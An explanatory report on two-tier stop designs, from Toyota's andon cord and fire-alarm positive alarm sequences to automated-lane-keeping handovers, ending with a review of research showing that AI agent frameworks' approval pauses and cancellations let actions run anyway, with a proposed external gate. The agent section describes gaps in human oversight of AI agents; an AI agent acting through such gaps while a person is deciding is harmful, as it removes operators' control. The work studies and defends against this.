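# Two-Tier Stops for Automated Systems: A Local Investigation Window Before a Global Halt, and How Long It Should Be

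## What a two-tier stop is, shown on Toyota's assembly line

A two-tier stop is a rule for handling faults in a process that runs continuously. When a person or a detector reports a fault, a local team gets a short, fixed period to resolve it, and the whole process halts only if the team fails. Factories, fire alarms, nuclear plants and stock exchanges have long used such rules. The best-known example is the andon cord, a rope that hangs above Toyota's car assembly lines. "Andon" is a Japanese word for a lamp, and in a factory it means the signboard that lights up when something goes wrong.

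A worker who pulls the andon cord on Toyota's assembly line is calling the team leader for help, and the line stops only if the problem is not solved within the time allotted to the worker's job. Many people believe that the pull itself stops the line, and Toyota's own publicity has encouraged them. Toyota Europe describes workers who pull the andon as "literally stopping the production line". In its virtual factory tour, Toyota tells visitors that work will not resume until the problem is resolved, which implies that work has already stopped. According to Toyota UK's *Andon*, the alert "automatically halts production". A reader objected in the comments on that page that Toyota's Kentucky plant had described a delayed stop. Toyota UK answered that both descriptions were essentially correct: the pull alerts the team leader, and the line stops if nobody resolves the issue in the period that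 follows. The Kentucky version is the accurate one, and the others are shorthand for it.

### From the pull to the stop

Toyota described this mechanism, which it calls the fixed-position stop system, in a booklet on its production system first issued in 1992. The consultant Mark Graban quotes the passage in full in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*. A worker who notices something abnormal pulls the rope or pushes a button, and a lamp numbered for that workstation immediately lights on a large signboard. The supervisor (in most other accounts the team leader, who heads a small group of workers) hurries there to help correct the problem. Meanwhile, the conveyor keeps carrying the car towards the "fixed position", the point at which one complete job ends. If they have not solved the problem when the car reaches that point, the line stops.

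Accounts differ on how the call ends. In the Lean Enterprise Institute's glossary entry *Fixed-Position Stop System*, the supervisor resets the signal to keep the line running if they judge that the repair will fit into the current work cycle. In Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory*, which draws on Jeffrey Liker and David Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, the leader pulls the cord a second time before the car reaches the fixed position, which turns the andon from yellow back to green. According to Toyota UK, a second pull at the Burnaston plant in England restarts a line that has already stopped. Plants may differ, and one cord could both cancel a pending stop and restart a stopped line. Where the leader has to reset the signal, the line stops if the leader does nothing.

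Toyota gives two reasons in the booklet for letting the line run on to the fixed position. The delay gives the supervisor time to resolve the problem, and it keeps the stations in step when the line does halt. Without the delay, a worker three stations away might have tightened only two of four bolts when the belt stopped, and would have to remember on restarting which ones were done. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* says that a stop at an arbitrary position would interrupt every other operation on the line and could cause mistakes such as incorrect assembly.

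According to the institute's entry on the fixed-position stop, Toyota also wanted to overcome workers' reluctance to pull the cord if doing so would immediately stop the whole line. If that account of the workers' motives is right, an instant stop protects less than it appears to, because workers will hold back the reports it depends on.

### How the job cycle sets the window

The conveyor sets the time available for a repair because, as Gemba Academy explains, each stretch of a moving line represents a fixed amount of time. The best-documented example is in *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System* (Spear and Bowen, 1999), which is based on a four-year study of more than 40 plants. It describes a worker installing the right-front seat of a Camry at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, who has 55 seconds to complete seven tasks in a set order. Marks on the floor divide each work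 area into tenths. A worker who passes the sixth mark is 33 seconds into the cycle and should have finished the fourth task at 31 seconds. If he is still on that task, both he and his team leader can see that he is behind. A worker with a problem must ask for help at once, and a designated assistant must respond immediately and resolve the problem within the cycle.

The leader therefore has whatever remains of the cycle to make the repair. A worker who pulls the cord at the sixth mark leaves the leader 22 seconds, and one who waits until the 50th second leaves 5 (own arithmetic). According to Lean Blog, Liker and Meier put the usual interval between the pull and the stop at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. On a 55-second job, that would mean pulling the cord between 25 and 50 seconds into the cycle (own arithmetic). Toyota fixes the place where the time runs out, so the length of the interval depends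 on when the worker pulls the cord. Most other two-tier stops allow a set period that starts at the signal.

Early calls are therefore valuable on the line, because every second a worker spends struggling alone leaves the leader less time. Spear and Bowen observed that managers elsewhere often find the rule counterintuitive, since they are used to encouraging people to try to solve a problem themselves before calling anyone.

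Some problems cannot be fixed within a cycle, and Toyota treats the resulting stops as useful. Toyota (1973) wrote in a handbook explaining its methods to suppliers that the first thing to teach a new person is how to stop the line. The handbook's example is a worker who needs 70 seconds for a job when the line allows 60. The worker should carry on at a normal pace, and the line should stop for 10 seconds in every cycle until supervisors and technicians have redesigned the work. Spear and Bowen similarly treat an assistant's failure to fix a problem within 55 seconds as a sign of something managers can correct. The signal may have been ambiguous, or the assistant may have been busy with other calls or lacked the skill.

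### Who answers the call

This system depends on someone being free to come. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* describes Graban's visit to the Takaoka plant in Toyota City, where he learned that there was on average one team leader for every eight workers. He saw leaders reach the station within seconds, and they usually fixed the problem, or established that there was none, before the line would have stopped. He estimated that this staffing took up 14% of the plant's labour. One leader for every eight workers is one person in nine, or about 11% (own arithmetic), so either the ratio or the percentage is imprecise. Either way, Toyota pays a substantial number of people to be available.

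Leaders also have to stay available when nothing is wrong. In Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?*, Graban cites a warning from Takehiko Harada, who wrote *Management Lessons from Taiichi Ohno*, against giving leaders routine production work when no lamp is lit. A leader who is busy fitting parts when a call comes will arrive late. Harada would have leaders spend quiet periods looking for the causes of earlier calls.

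How many workers one leader can cover depends on how often they call. Spear and Bowen report that Toyota sets team sizes by the types of problem it expects, the help workers need and the leader's ability. A calculation not taken from these accounts shows why call frequency matters. If eight workers share a leader and each independently calls in one cycle out of fifty, two or more calls will fall in the same cycle about 1% of the time. If each calls in one cycle out of twenty, the figure rises to about 6%, so making calls two and a half times as frequent makes collisions more than five times as frequent. This fits Liker and Meier's advice, which Lean Blog passes on, that a company should not introduce the cord until its process is stable and its leaders are in place, since otherwise calls swamp the people who are supposed to answer them.

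### Origins

As Harada remembers it, Toyota's first andon had both steps before the rope was introduced. It was on an engine machining line at the Honsha plant, called Koromo until 1960. A worker who did not expect to finish the job in time pressed a call button, which lit a yellow lamp. If the team had not caught up by the designated stopping point, the lamp turned red and the line stopped. Sources disagree on the date. A timeline by Art Smalley, citing the historian Michael Cusumano, puts the first andon lights in 1957, while Toyota UK traces the company's use of the system to 1950.

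Ford had a stop cord earlier still. Edwin Norwood's 1931 book *Ford: Men and Methods*, excerpted on Michel Baudin's blog, describes the one at the River Rouge works near Detroit. Any worker there could pull an overhead cord to stop the conveyor at once. A lamp then lit in a control room, where an operator watched the clock, and if it was still burning after two minutes, a mechanic went to investigate. Ford's two minutes therefore began once the line had stopped, whereas Toyota's leader starts work while the line is still moving. Lean Blog considers it plausible that Toyota learned of the cord from Ford, whose factories its executives studied in 1950, but has found no proof.

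### The parts of a two-tier stop

The line supplies an example for nearly every part of the general design, though a few of the parts fit it poorly.

| Term | Meaning | On Toyota's line |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The signal, from a person or a detector, that starts the clock | The pull on the cord or the push on the button |
| Window | The fixed period in which the local team may resolve the fault before the global halt | The rest of the job cycle |
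| Responder | The person or team that must investigate during the window | The team leader |
| Acknowledgement | The responder's confirmation that someone has taken up the trigger | The leader's arrival at the station |
| Cell | The smallest part of the process that operators can hold while the rest runs | No exact counterpart: one station cannot stop alone |
| Local hold | Stopping or restricting only the affected cell while the window is open | None: the car moves on with the conveyor |
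| Global halt | The stop of the whole process, as opposed to the part with the fault | The stop at the fixed position |
| Escape time | The time a fault needs to spread beyond its cell or do damage that nobody can undo | Roughly, the time until later work covers the fault |
| Expiry default | What the system does if nobody has acted when the window closes | The line stops |
| Override signal | New evidence that ends the window early and halts everything at once | For instance, a leader's discovery that someone is in danger |
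| Backstop | A hard upper limit on the window that no calculation or approval can extend | The end of the job cycle |
| Conversion rate | The share of windows that end in a global halt | Low at Takaoka, where the line rarely stopped |
| Halt cost | The loss from one global halt, including restart | Lost output while every station waits and gets back in step |
| Harm rate | The damage per unit of time that a real fault does while the window is open, beyond what it would do after a halt | Extra rework as assembly continues around the fault |

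The override signal is a hypothetical example. The accounts of the cord describe the ordinary case, in which letting the line run a few more seconds does little harm.

Acknowledging a problem is easy to confuse with resolving it. A leader who has reached the station has acknowledged the call, but the car keeps moving towards the fixed position, and the line will stop there unless the repair succeeds. A system that lets acknowledgement alone cancel the halt is weaker than Toyota's.

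The comparison fits the cell less well, because all the stations on one conveyor move together and nobody can stop a single station while its neighbours carry on. The halt is global for the stations on that conveyor, but it need not reach the rest of the factory, since small buffers of cars separate one segment of the line from the next.

The design works for cars largely because Toyota's window is seldom longer than the escape time. The window closes at the end of the job, when the car would pass to the next worker, who might build over the fault. The layout of the line therefore limits the window without any calculation. Escape times still vary between faults. Graban's guide at Takaoka pointed out that a plant can correct some problems, such as one with a steering wheel, at the end of the line, but by then it can't reach a wiring harness deep inside the car.

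### Emergency stops, plain alerts and binary rules

An emergency stop halts the process as soon as it is triggered, before anyone investigates. Ford's cord worked this way, and so do many of Toyota's machines, which Toyota says stop automatically when they detect an abnormality. Toyota uses the fixed-position stop for manual work on moving lines, where a sudden halt would disturb many people in the middle of a task.

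A plain alert lights a lamp or sends a message, and the process continues even if nobody responds. On a Toyota line, an unanswered andon call ends in a stop, so the andon is more than a plain alert, although Toyota's Kentucky plant has called it "more of an alert system".

A binary rule allows only two responses to a fault, halting everything at once or continuing. Whoever notices the fault must make the whole decision when they know least about it. Under this rule, a worker who sees a bolt that may be loose must either stop dozens of colleagues over a suspicion or let the car go. A two-tier stop lets the worker report the suspicion with little disruption and postpones the decision to halt until a second person has looked.

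If the fault is real, the process keeps doing damage at the harm rate until the window closes. But the window avoids the halt cost each time the responder clears a fault in time. Designers have to weigh these effects to decide when a window is better than a binary rule and how long it should be. Toyota could take the length from its conveyor, which already divided the work into jobs of about a minute and brought every car to a natural stopping point at the end of each. Most other processes have no such interval, so their designers have to work one out.

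## Starting the clock, and what happens when it runs out

The conveyor sets the time limit on a car assembly line, but buildings have nothing similar, so the US fire alarm code (NFPA 72, from the National Fire Protection Association) sets the limit in seconds. It ordinarily requires an immediate halt, with horns and strobe lights starting within 10 seconds of a detector's signal, according to Rietz (2017), in *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification*. With the approval of the local official who enforces the code, a building can instead use a "positive alarm sequence", which gives trained staff about three minutes to check for a fire before everyone has to leave.

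### The positive alarm sequence

In the sequence described in the U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Alarms & Detection* (2012), the general alarm stays silent when a detector activates, and trained staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge the signal at the control panel. If they do, they get another 180 seconds to investigate. If they find no fire, they reset the system and normal activity continues. The general alarm sounds automatically if nobody acknowledges the signal, if nobody resets the system in time, or if another device detects fire. The longest possible delay is therefore 195 seconds (own arithmetic).

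The detector's signal is the trigger here, and the general alarm is the global halt because it empties the building. Engineers often write such rules as a state machine, which lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. This one needs five states: normal, triggered, acknowledged, cleared and halted.

```
on a signal from device d:
    if state is NORMAL:
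        first = d
        state = TRIGGERED
        start clock at 15 seconds
    else if state is TRIGGERED or ACKNOWLEDGED, and d is not first:
        state = HALTED                # override signal

on acknowledgement, if state is TRIGGERED:
    state = ACKNOWLEDGED
    restart clock at 180 seconds

on reset, if state is ACKNOWLEDGED:
    stop clock
    state = CLEARED
    record who reset it and why
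    state = NORMAL

when the clock reaches zero:
    state = HALTED                    # expiry default
```

If no one acts before the clock runs out, the system halts. Returning to normal takes two deliberate acts, an acknowledgement and then a reset. The pseudocode differs from the fire code in two ways. It records each reset, and it lets a second device end the first 15 seconds early. Accounts of the code describe that rule only for the 180-second investigation, but the pseudocode extends it because a growing fire is just as urgent before anyone has acknowledged it.

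### Absent responders, slow responders and growing fires

The 15-second limit is there in case the control room is empty. If the system had a single 195-second clock, a fire that started while the guard was away would burn for the full 195 seconds before anyone else heard an alarm. With a separate limit for acknowledgement, the delay is 15 seconds. The limit can be that short because a guard who is present only has to press a button.

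Acknowledgement is also risky, because a guard who presses the button out of habit and then does nothing lets a real fire burn for three more minutes. As on Toyota's line, acknowledgement alone must not cancel the halt.

The 180-second limit guards against a responder who is present but slow. Someone may go to the wrong floor, find a locked door, or keep looking because they aren't sure. When the time runs out, the building empties even though nobody has confirmed a fire. Rietz thinks three minutes is demanding, because staff have to identify the device, work out what set it off and decide whether to reset the system in that time.

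To guard against a growing fault, Rietz specifies that the second alarm must come from a different device. A single detector may be dirty or badly placed, and its repeated signals could all have the same harmless cause. A signal from elsewhere makes that explanation less likely and suggests that smoke is spreading. Theatrical fog could also drift from one detector to the next, so the rule will cause some needless evacuations, but it keeps staff from spending the rest of their three minutes investigating a fire that is already spreading.

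The sequence can apply to only some detectors or some hours. Rietz gives the example of a theatre that uses it during performances, when trained staff are watching and stage smoke is likely, and returns to immediate alarms when the building is empty. A window is useful only while someone is available to respond, so a designer can remove it at other times.

Some triggers may not warrant a window. California's amendments to the code, which the website Corada reproduces, exclude smoke detectors in patients' rooms from the positive alarm sequence, presumably because patients may be unable to leave without help. The national code formerly excluded manual pull stations, the wall-mounted levers that people use to report a fire, but since the 2022 edition it has let the local official include them. Security Sales & Integration's *Latest Proposed NFPA 72 Updates Address Definitions, Cybersecurity*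 (2020) attributes the change to the risk that an attacker with a gun might set off the alarm to bring people out into the open. The drawback is that someone who has seen flames and pulled the lever may wait up to 195 seconds for the general alarm, unless a second device ends the window sooner.

### Why the presignal system is weaker

NFPA 72 also contains an older design, the presignal system. The first signal sounds only in a place where someone is always on duty, such as a control room or fire brigade station, and the general alarm does not sound until someone there triggers it. According to Rietz, the code sets no limit on how long that person may take. The code also mentions a version in which the equipment delays the general alarm by more than a minute. The U.S. Fire Administration says someone must intervene in either version.

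The two designs can look alike while staff are doing their jobs. They differ when nobody acts, because a presignal system's default when time runs out is to let normal activity continue. If the attendant has left the room, collapsed or not yet decided what to do, the occupants hear nothing. Further detectors may not help either, since Rietz explains that ordinary alarm devices in such a system do not set off the general alarm automatically.

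An example with invented figures shows how the default affects what happens when attendants fail to respond. Suppose they miss one signal in 50, one signal in 20 comes from a real fire, and they are equally likely to miss real fires and false alarms. Out of 1,000 signals, they would miss 20, including one real fire. A presignal system would leave the occupants unwarned in that fire. A positive alarm sequence would sound the alarm all 20 times, causing 19 needless evacuations. On these figures, the presignal default is better only if 19 needless evacuations do more harm than one fire without a general alarm.

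That might be true in some buildings. Rietz suggests airports, government facilities and large convention centres, where evacuation can hurt people and trained responders are close by. Staff in a very large building may also need more than three minutes to reach the detector. The fire service can respond to the first signal too, so firefighters may be on their way while the alarm is still silent. But all of this depends on the person at the control point, and the code has no safeguard if that person fails.

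NFPA 101, the association's code on protecting occupants, also restricts the presignal system. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *An overview of fire alarm notification strategies* reports that its chapters for new buildings do not allow the system, although some of its chapters for existing buildings do. NFPA 101 permits the positive alarm sequence in selected types of building.

Both designs appear to be unchanged in the 2025 edition of NFPA 72, which is the current one according to ICC's sales listing, *NFPA 72, National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code, 2025 Edition*. In Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat* (2025), Shane Clary, who serves on several NFPA technical committees, reviews the changes to the chapter that contains both designs and mentions no change to either.

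Clary reports tighter rules for a related feature, alarm verification, in which the panel waits up to a minute to see whether a smoke detector still senses smoke before accepting its signal. Installers may now enable it only where nuisance alarms have occurred or are likely. Verification delays the trigger, so adding it to a positive alarm sequence could stretch the total delay from 195 seconds to 255 (own arithmetic). Rietz quotes the code's official handbook, which warns against compounding delays in this way. Designers should therefore measure the whole delay from the first sign of a fault, because even a short window may start late.

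### A driver's ten seconds

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies a similar design to cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves within a motorway lane. When the system can no longer continue, for instance because the lane markings have disappeared, it issues a "transition demand", a visual warning with sound or vibration. The car keeps driving, and the warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car stops itself with a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand.

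Those 10 seconds are a minimum, meant to give the driver time to look up and understand the road, whereas the fire code's 180 are a maximum, meant to limit how long the fault can continue. The clause that sets the 10 seconds gives no deadline for the manoeuvre, but manufacturers must still meet the regulation's general duty to keep the car free of unreasonable risk.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation covers, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, which the regulation treats as the normal upper limit for this manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres (own arithmetic). The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. When a handover can be foreseen, at a motorway exit for example, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit without the driver's help, which on these figures is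 at least 520 metres ahead.

A severe failure can override the period, cutting it short or eliminating it. If the car loses its power supply, its brakes fail or a tyre suddenly loses pressure, the system may start the manoeuvre at once. Manufacturers must declare which failures lead to an immediate stop. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve to avoid it, but the demand to the driver continues.

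The regulation also requires the system to detect an absent responder before anything else has gone wrong, whereas a fire panel reveals an empty control room only after a detector has gone off. The system monitors signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movements. If it cannot confirm at least two of them within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the driver ignores the warning for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. It also issues a demand if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

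These rules may not apply to the next generation of cars. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, and an official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to take effect in January 2027. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they were already approved under the new rules.

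### Who may clear a trigger, and on what evidence

The investigation window depends on a good rule for who can stop the clock. Rietz found that the 2016 edition of the fire code required "trained personnel" to investigate but did not define the term. Consulting-Specifying Engineer quotes a later definition of a qualified person as someone competent who has met training requirements acceptable to the local authority, so the official who approves the system sets the standard. On Toyota's line, the team leader clears the call, so a second person has looked at the problem. Requiring a second person is worth copying wherever the person who raised the trigger might be under pressure to withdraw it.

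If a second signal arrives during the window, it should not restart the clock when it comes from the same source, and it should halt the process when it comes from an independent one. If every new signal restarted the clock, a detector that went off every 170 seconds could keep a 180-second window open indefinitely, and the worst faults, which produce the most signals, would be the last to cause a halt.

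Resets can create the same problem. A responder who clears the trigger every three minutes gets a new window each time the detector goes off again, and the pseudocode above doesn't prevent this. One remedy is to give no window to a trigger from the same place soon after a reset. Another is to limit the total length of successive windows. Either would cause some unnecessary halts when a faulty detector keeps going off, but such a detector needs repair anyway. Rietz argues that owners should fix the system that causes nuisance alarms rather than use a delay to hide them.

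The last choice is how much evidence a reset requires. Under the positive alarm sequence, a reset rests on a trained person's judgement that there is no fire. Under Regulation No. 157, the car checks the evidence. A driver who responds to the demand by taking hold of the steering wheel regains control only if the system also confirms that they are attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze. The original problem may remain, but evidence that the driver is ready is enough in a car because the driver takes over the task that the system could not continue. If the same process will continue after the reset, the responder should have to show that the fault is gone or was never there.

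A stricter standard of evidence prevents some mistaken resets, but it also raises the conversion rate because responders more often run out of time to meet it. A designer can ease that conflict by asking for evidence that suits the fault and is quick to collect, such as a look at the room where the detector went off.

Restarting can require more once the clock has run out and the system has halted. Under Regulation No. 157, a car that has stopped itself may not move off again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine is next started. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) lists a later amendment that changed the terminology for that engine cycle, so the current wording may differ.

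## What keeps running while the window is open

A two-tier stop works only if the window closes before the fault escapes. The escape time, before the fault spreads or does lasting damage, starts when the fault begins. The window starts later, when a person or a detector notices the fault, and the global halt takes a while to take effect after the window closes. All three periods have to fit inside the escape time:

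time to notice + window + time to halt < escape time

Suppose a fault takes 10 minutes to spread, detecting it takes 2 minutes, and stopping the process takes 1 minute. The window must then be shorter than 7 minutes. If detection took 9 minutes, there would be no time for a window, and even an immediate halt would come only just in time.

### Running on, restricting and holding

Designers can lengthen the escape time by changing what the affected cell does during the investigation. The least disruptive choice is to let the cell keep running, as a Toyota line does while the team leader works on the car. This is safe if the escape time is long enough and someone can still find and repair whatever the cell produces in the meantime.

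A restricted cell keeps running but can no longer take actions that could do lasting harm. Stock exchanges similarly let a share keep trading, but only within a band of prices. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, could keep reading files but lose permission to delete them or send email. This is safe only if the designer has correctly identified the harmful actions, because the fault can still do damage through any action that remains.

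Holding the cell suits faults that would otherwise escape before anyone could investigate them, provided the hold works and stopping does not itself cause harm. Stopping a car at motorway speed is dangerous, so the UN rules usually let it drive on while it warns the driver. Once a hold is working, the window can last as long as the rest of the process can manage without the held cell, regardless of the escape time.

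### Buffers between line segments

A single station on a car assembly line cannot stop alone, but a whole segment can if cars it has already finished are waiting between it and the next segment. The segment is then the plant's cell, and stopping it is a local hold.

AllAboutLean's *Evolution of Toyota Assembly Line Layout* describes Christoph Roser's visit to Toyota's Motomachi plant, where small buffers separated eight segments of the assembly line. He measured a cycle of 2 minutes 20 seconds per car and reports that only stops longer than four or five cycles affected other segments. After a segment stops, a responder there therefore has between 9 minutes 20 seconds and 11 minutes 40 seconds before the next one runs out of cars (this report's calculation).

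Other figures for a single buffer are close to this. Flinchbaugh (1998), in *Implementing Lean Manufacturing Through Factory Design*, gives an example of a Toyota plant that makes a car every 60 seconds and keeps about ten cars in a buffer. He also built a mathematical model of two segments for Chrysler. His teaching case based on that model, *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, uses a buffer with room for 15 cars and a downstream cycle of 103 seconds.

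| Buffer | Cars or job cycles | Seconds per car | Time until the next segment runs out (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motomachi, as observed | 4 to 5 | 140 | 9 min 20 s to 11 min 40 s |
| Toyota example from 1998 | About 10 | 60 | About 10 min |
| Chrysler model, buffer full | 15 | 103 | 25 min 45 s |
| Chrysler model, average contents | About 6 | 103 | About 10 min |

The last two rows differ because a buffer is rarely full when a stop occurs. In the model, the 15-car buffer holds about six cars on average, so a designer who counted on its full capacity would expect more than twice the time usually available. The segment before the stopped one can keep working by filling the empty places. With nine places free and a car arriving every 100 seconds, it can continue for 15 minutes (own arithmetic).

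According to Lean Blog, Liker and Meier put Toyota's buffers at no more than about 10 minutes in total. If that total covers every buffer on a line, each would be far smaller than those at Motomachi, where seven buffers of four or five cycles each add up to more than an hour by our calculation.

The model also shows why it is worth dividing the line. Flinchbaugh assumes, from Toyota data, that each station stops the line about once in 550 jobs. The chance that at least one of a segment's 33 stations stops it in a given cycle is

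1 − (1 − 1/550)³³ ≈ 5.8%

which is about one stop every 17 cycles. If the six segments in his base case were a single line of 198 stations, the chance would rise to about 30% per cycle (own arithmetic). Shorter segments also make people more willing to call a stop. Roser writes that workers on long lines felt guilty about interrupting many colleagues they did not know, whereas a stop at Motomachi involved only about fourteen people.

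In Flinchbaugh's model, the first few buffer places sharply reduce the chance that the next segment runs out of cars, and later ones add little. Larger buffers also take up money and floor space, and cars that wait longer between segments are more likely to be damaged. He sized the buffers for andon stops and short breakdowns, so a major breakdown would still affect other segments.

A buffer can also pass the fault on. If a segment has been fitting a bad part for several minutes before anyone notices, the cars in the buffer contain it too, and the next segment will build over it while the first is stopped. Toyota's Miyata plant reduces this risk by having each of its 11 segments check its work before passing the car on. According to Toyota's *Rapid Growth of the Japanese Market and Development of the Lexus*, defects fell by nearly 80% compared with conventional long lines, and productivity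 rose by 10%. The plant was new and also differed in other ways, so these company figures do not isolate the effect of the checks.

### When a software pause does not hold

Software agents may keep acting after an operator has paused them, unlike cars on a stopped conveyor, which stay where they are. Developers usually build agents on a framework, a library that passes the model's requests to tools and keeps track of the work. Most frameworks can pause for a person's approval, cancel a run or stop it at a deadline. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks and found that none reliably stopped every action.

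Five of the six frameworks ask for approval before an action: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan tested just its cancellation and timeouts.

For the main tests, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could show each failure, replacing the language model's decisions with ordinary functions and each outside action with a log entry. The log recorded whether an action took place before or after a pause, a rejection, a cancellation or a timeout. Because the workflows were fixed, any failure came from the framework and not from a model's unpredictable choices.

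Khan measured the frameworks against a four-clause "barrier contract" covering actions that need approval or that the operator has tried to stop.

| Clause | Failure | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered by the pause runs before the person decides | A parallel action completes during the pause | All five frameworks with approval before action |
| A rejected action never runs | The action has already happened when the person rejects it | The same five |
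| Each action runs at most once, even after a resume | Work done before the pause runs again | LangGraph and LangGraph.js |
| Nothing more happens once the caller sees a cancellation or timeout | An action lands late | Cancellation: all six, for at least one kind of tool. Timeout: LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework |

The first failure, which Khan calls a sibling leak, occurs because a framework can run several branches of work at once. An approval request suspends only its own branch, so an action in a neighbouring branch continues. In every failing test, that action finished before the framework returned control to anyone who could approve or reject it, so a faster human decision would not have helped. This also causes the second failure, because a person cannot prevent an action that has already finished.

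To find the limits of the leak, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch. A LangGraph developer who knows about the leak can avoid it by placing every risky action behind the approval request or in a later step.

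When a workflow resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted part from its beginning, so work already done in that part is repeated. If that part charged a customer's card before asking for approval, the card may be charged twice. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK keep a record of completed work and did not repeat it in testing.

Whether a tool can still act after it is cancelled depends on how it runs. In Python, tools that run on a separate worker thread can finish after the framework reports that it has cancelled them. Tools written to cooperate with Python's scheduling stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them, but equivalent code in LangGraph.js did not. Frameworks varied more in how they handled timeouts. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished, while the OpenAI Agents SDK rejected a time limit on a tool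 that it could not interrupt. This is inconvenient, but the developer learns about the problem before the agent runs.

Khan calls these results a mismatch between what operators expect and what the controls do, but does not claim that every one is a bug. LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow stops, but no framework formally guarantees the four clauses. A developer who wants approval for a single payment may not mind if other branches continue, but someone investigating a suspected fault usually does. A designer of a two-tier stop therefore cannot assume that an approval pause will work as a local hold.

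### How often live agents trigger the leak

A leak can occur only if the model requests a consequential action in the same turn as another call. Khan gave four models three tasks chosen to provoke this pattern and ran each model 300 times on LangGraph. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the action took place during the approval pause.

| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
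| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 |

Every run in which a model produced the pattern ended in a leak. This is not very surprising, because Khan's test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, and earlier tests had already shown that such an action would go ahead. Khan also says the result is close to what the mechanism predicts. The rate at which models produce the pattern could have come out differently, but it reflects three tasks picked for that purpose.

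In ordinary work, models much less often combined an action needing approval with a harmless lookup in the same batch of calls. Khan examined 431 turns in which two models used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. None of the 71 batches that included an action needing approval also included a harmless lookup.

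A different form of the problem did appear there, as GPT-4o put two consequential actions in 9 of its 52 batches. When Khan gave it tasks with two independent steps, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. In the benchmark, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions. The risk therefore depends heavily on the work, and probably on the model too. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rates are weak evidence about newer models.

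### Putting the hold outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options. It can make every other action wait until the approval is settled, which loses some of the benefit of working in parallel. It can let some actions through while the approval is pending. Or it can check each action just before it takes effect, using a component that does not depend on how the branches are scheduled. A sturdier engine does not remove this choice. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records completed work to recover from crashes, and found that it prevented repeated work but still let parallel actions through during a pause. Temporal's documentation does not suggest that it would stop them.

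Khan's solution, SoundGate, is a small separate program that must release each action before it can happen. The tool sends SoundGate a request that identifies the run and the action. SoundGate refuses the request if someone has cancelled the run, if a person has rejected the action, or if the same action has already been released. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a decision arrives. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. On τ-bench, it refused no legitimate action and added about a millisecond to each.

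The hold applies only to the action that the tool submits. The agent can keep reading, calculating and preparing further requests, so it is restricted but not fully stopped. SoundGate itself has no time limit, but Khan shows that a separate timer can reject an action when its approval period runs out, and that a late approval cannot revive it. Rejecting on expiry is a safe default for a single action, but a two-tier stop would also have to cancel every run when the time runs out.

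All of this depends on every action with an outside effect passing through the gate, a condition Khan calls complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool acts unchecked, perhaps without anyone noticing. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block a tool's network traffic to anything except the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time it is used. Other settings can block writing to files and sharing memory with other programs. Even then, the gate cannot recall an action it has already released, such as a payment on its way to a bank.

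The evidence comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher, Khan, who also built the proposed solution. The framework tests are the easier part to trust because they are short, name the exact versions and need no paid model. Khan repeated them in at least three computing environments, but someone else still needs to repeat them, and a new release could change any of the results. For SoundGate, Khan used mathematical proofs to check a model of its decision rules, then compared the model with the code in about 12 million test operations and found no difference. This is strong testing of a small program, but it does not show that a company would manage to route every action through SoundGate.

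Public bug reports give partial support. Khan found thirteen relevant incidents, six involving repeated work and two involving cancellation. The other five involve handling several approval requests at once, and none describes an action taken while a person was deciding. Tests demonstrate the leak well, but Khan has no confirmed case of it in ordinary use.

### How faults spread between components

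Even a successful hold can cause trouble elsewhere if other components are waiting for the stopped one. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, examined 150 incidents in systems that combine language models with search, tools and other software. When one tool became slow, the program coordinating the work kept its requests open, which used up memory and blocked others. These systems had, in effect, no buffer, and in 8 of 10 such incidents their total output fell by 60–80% within minutes.

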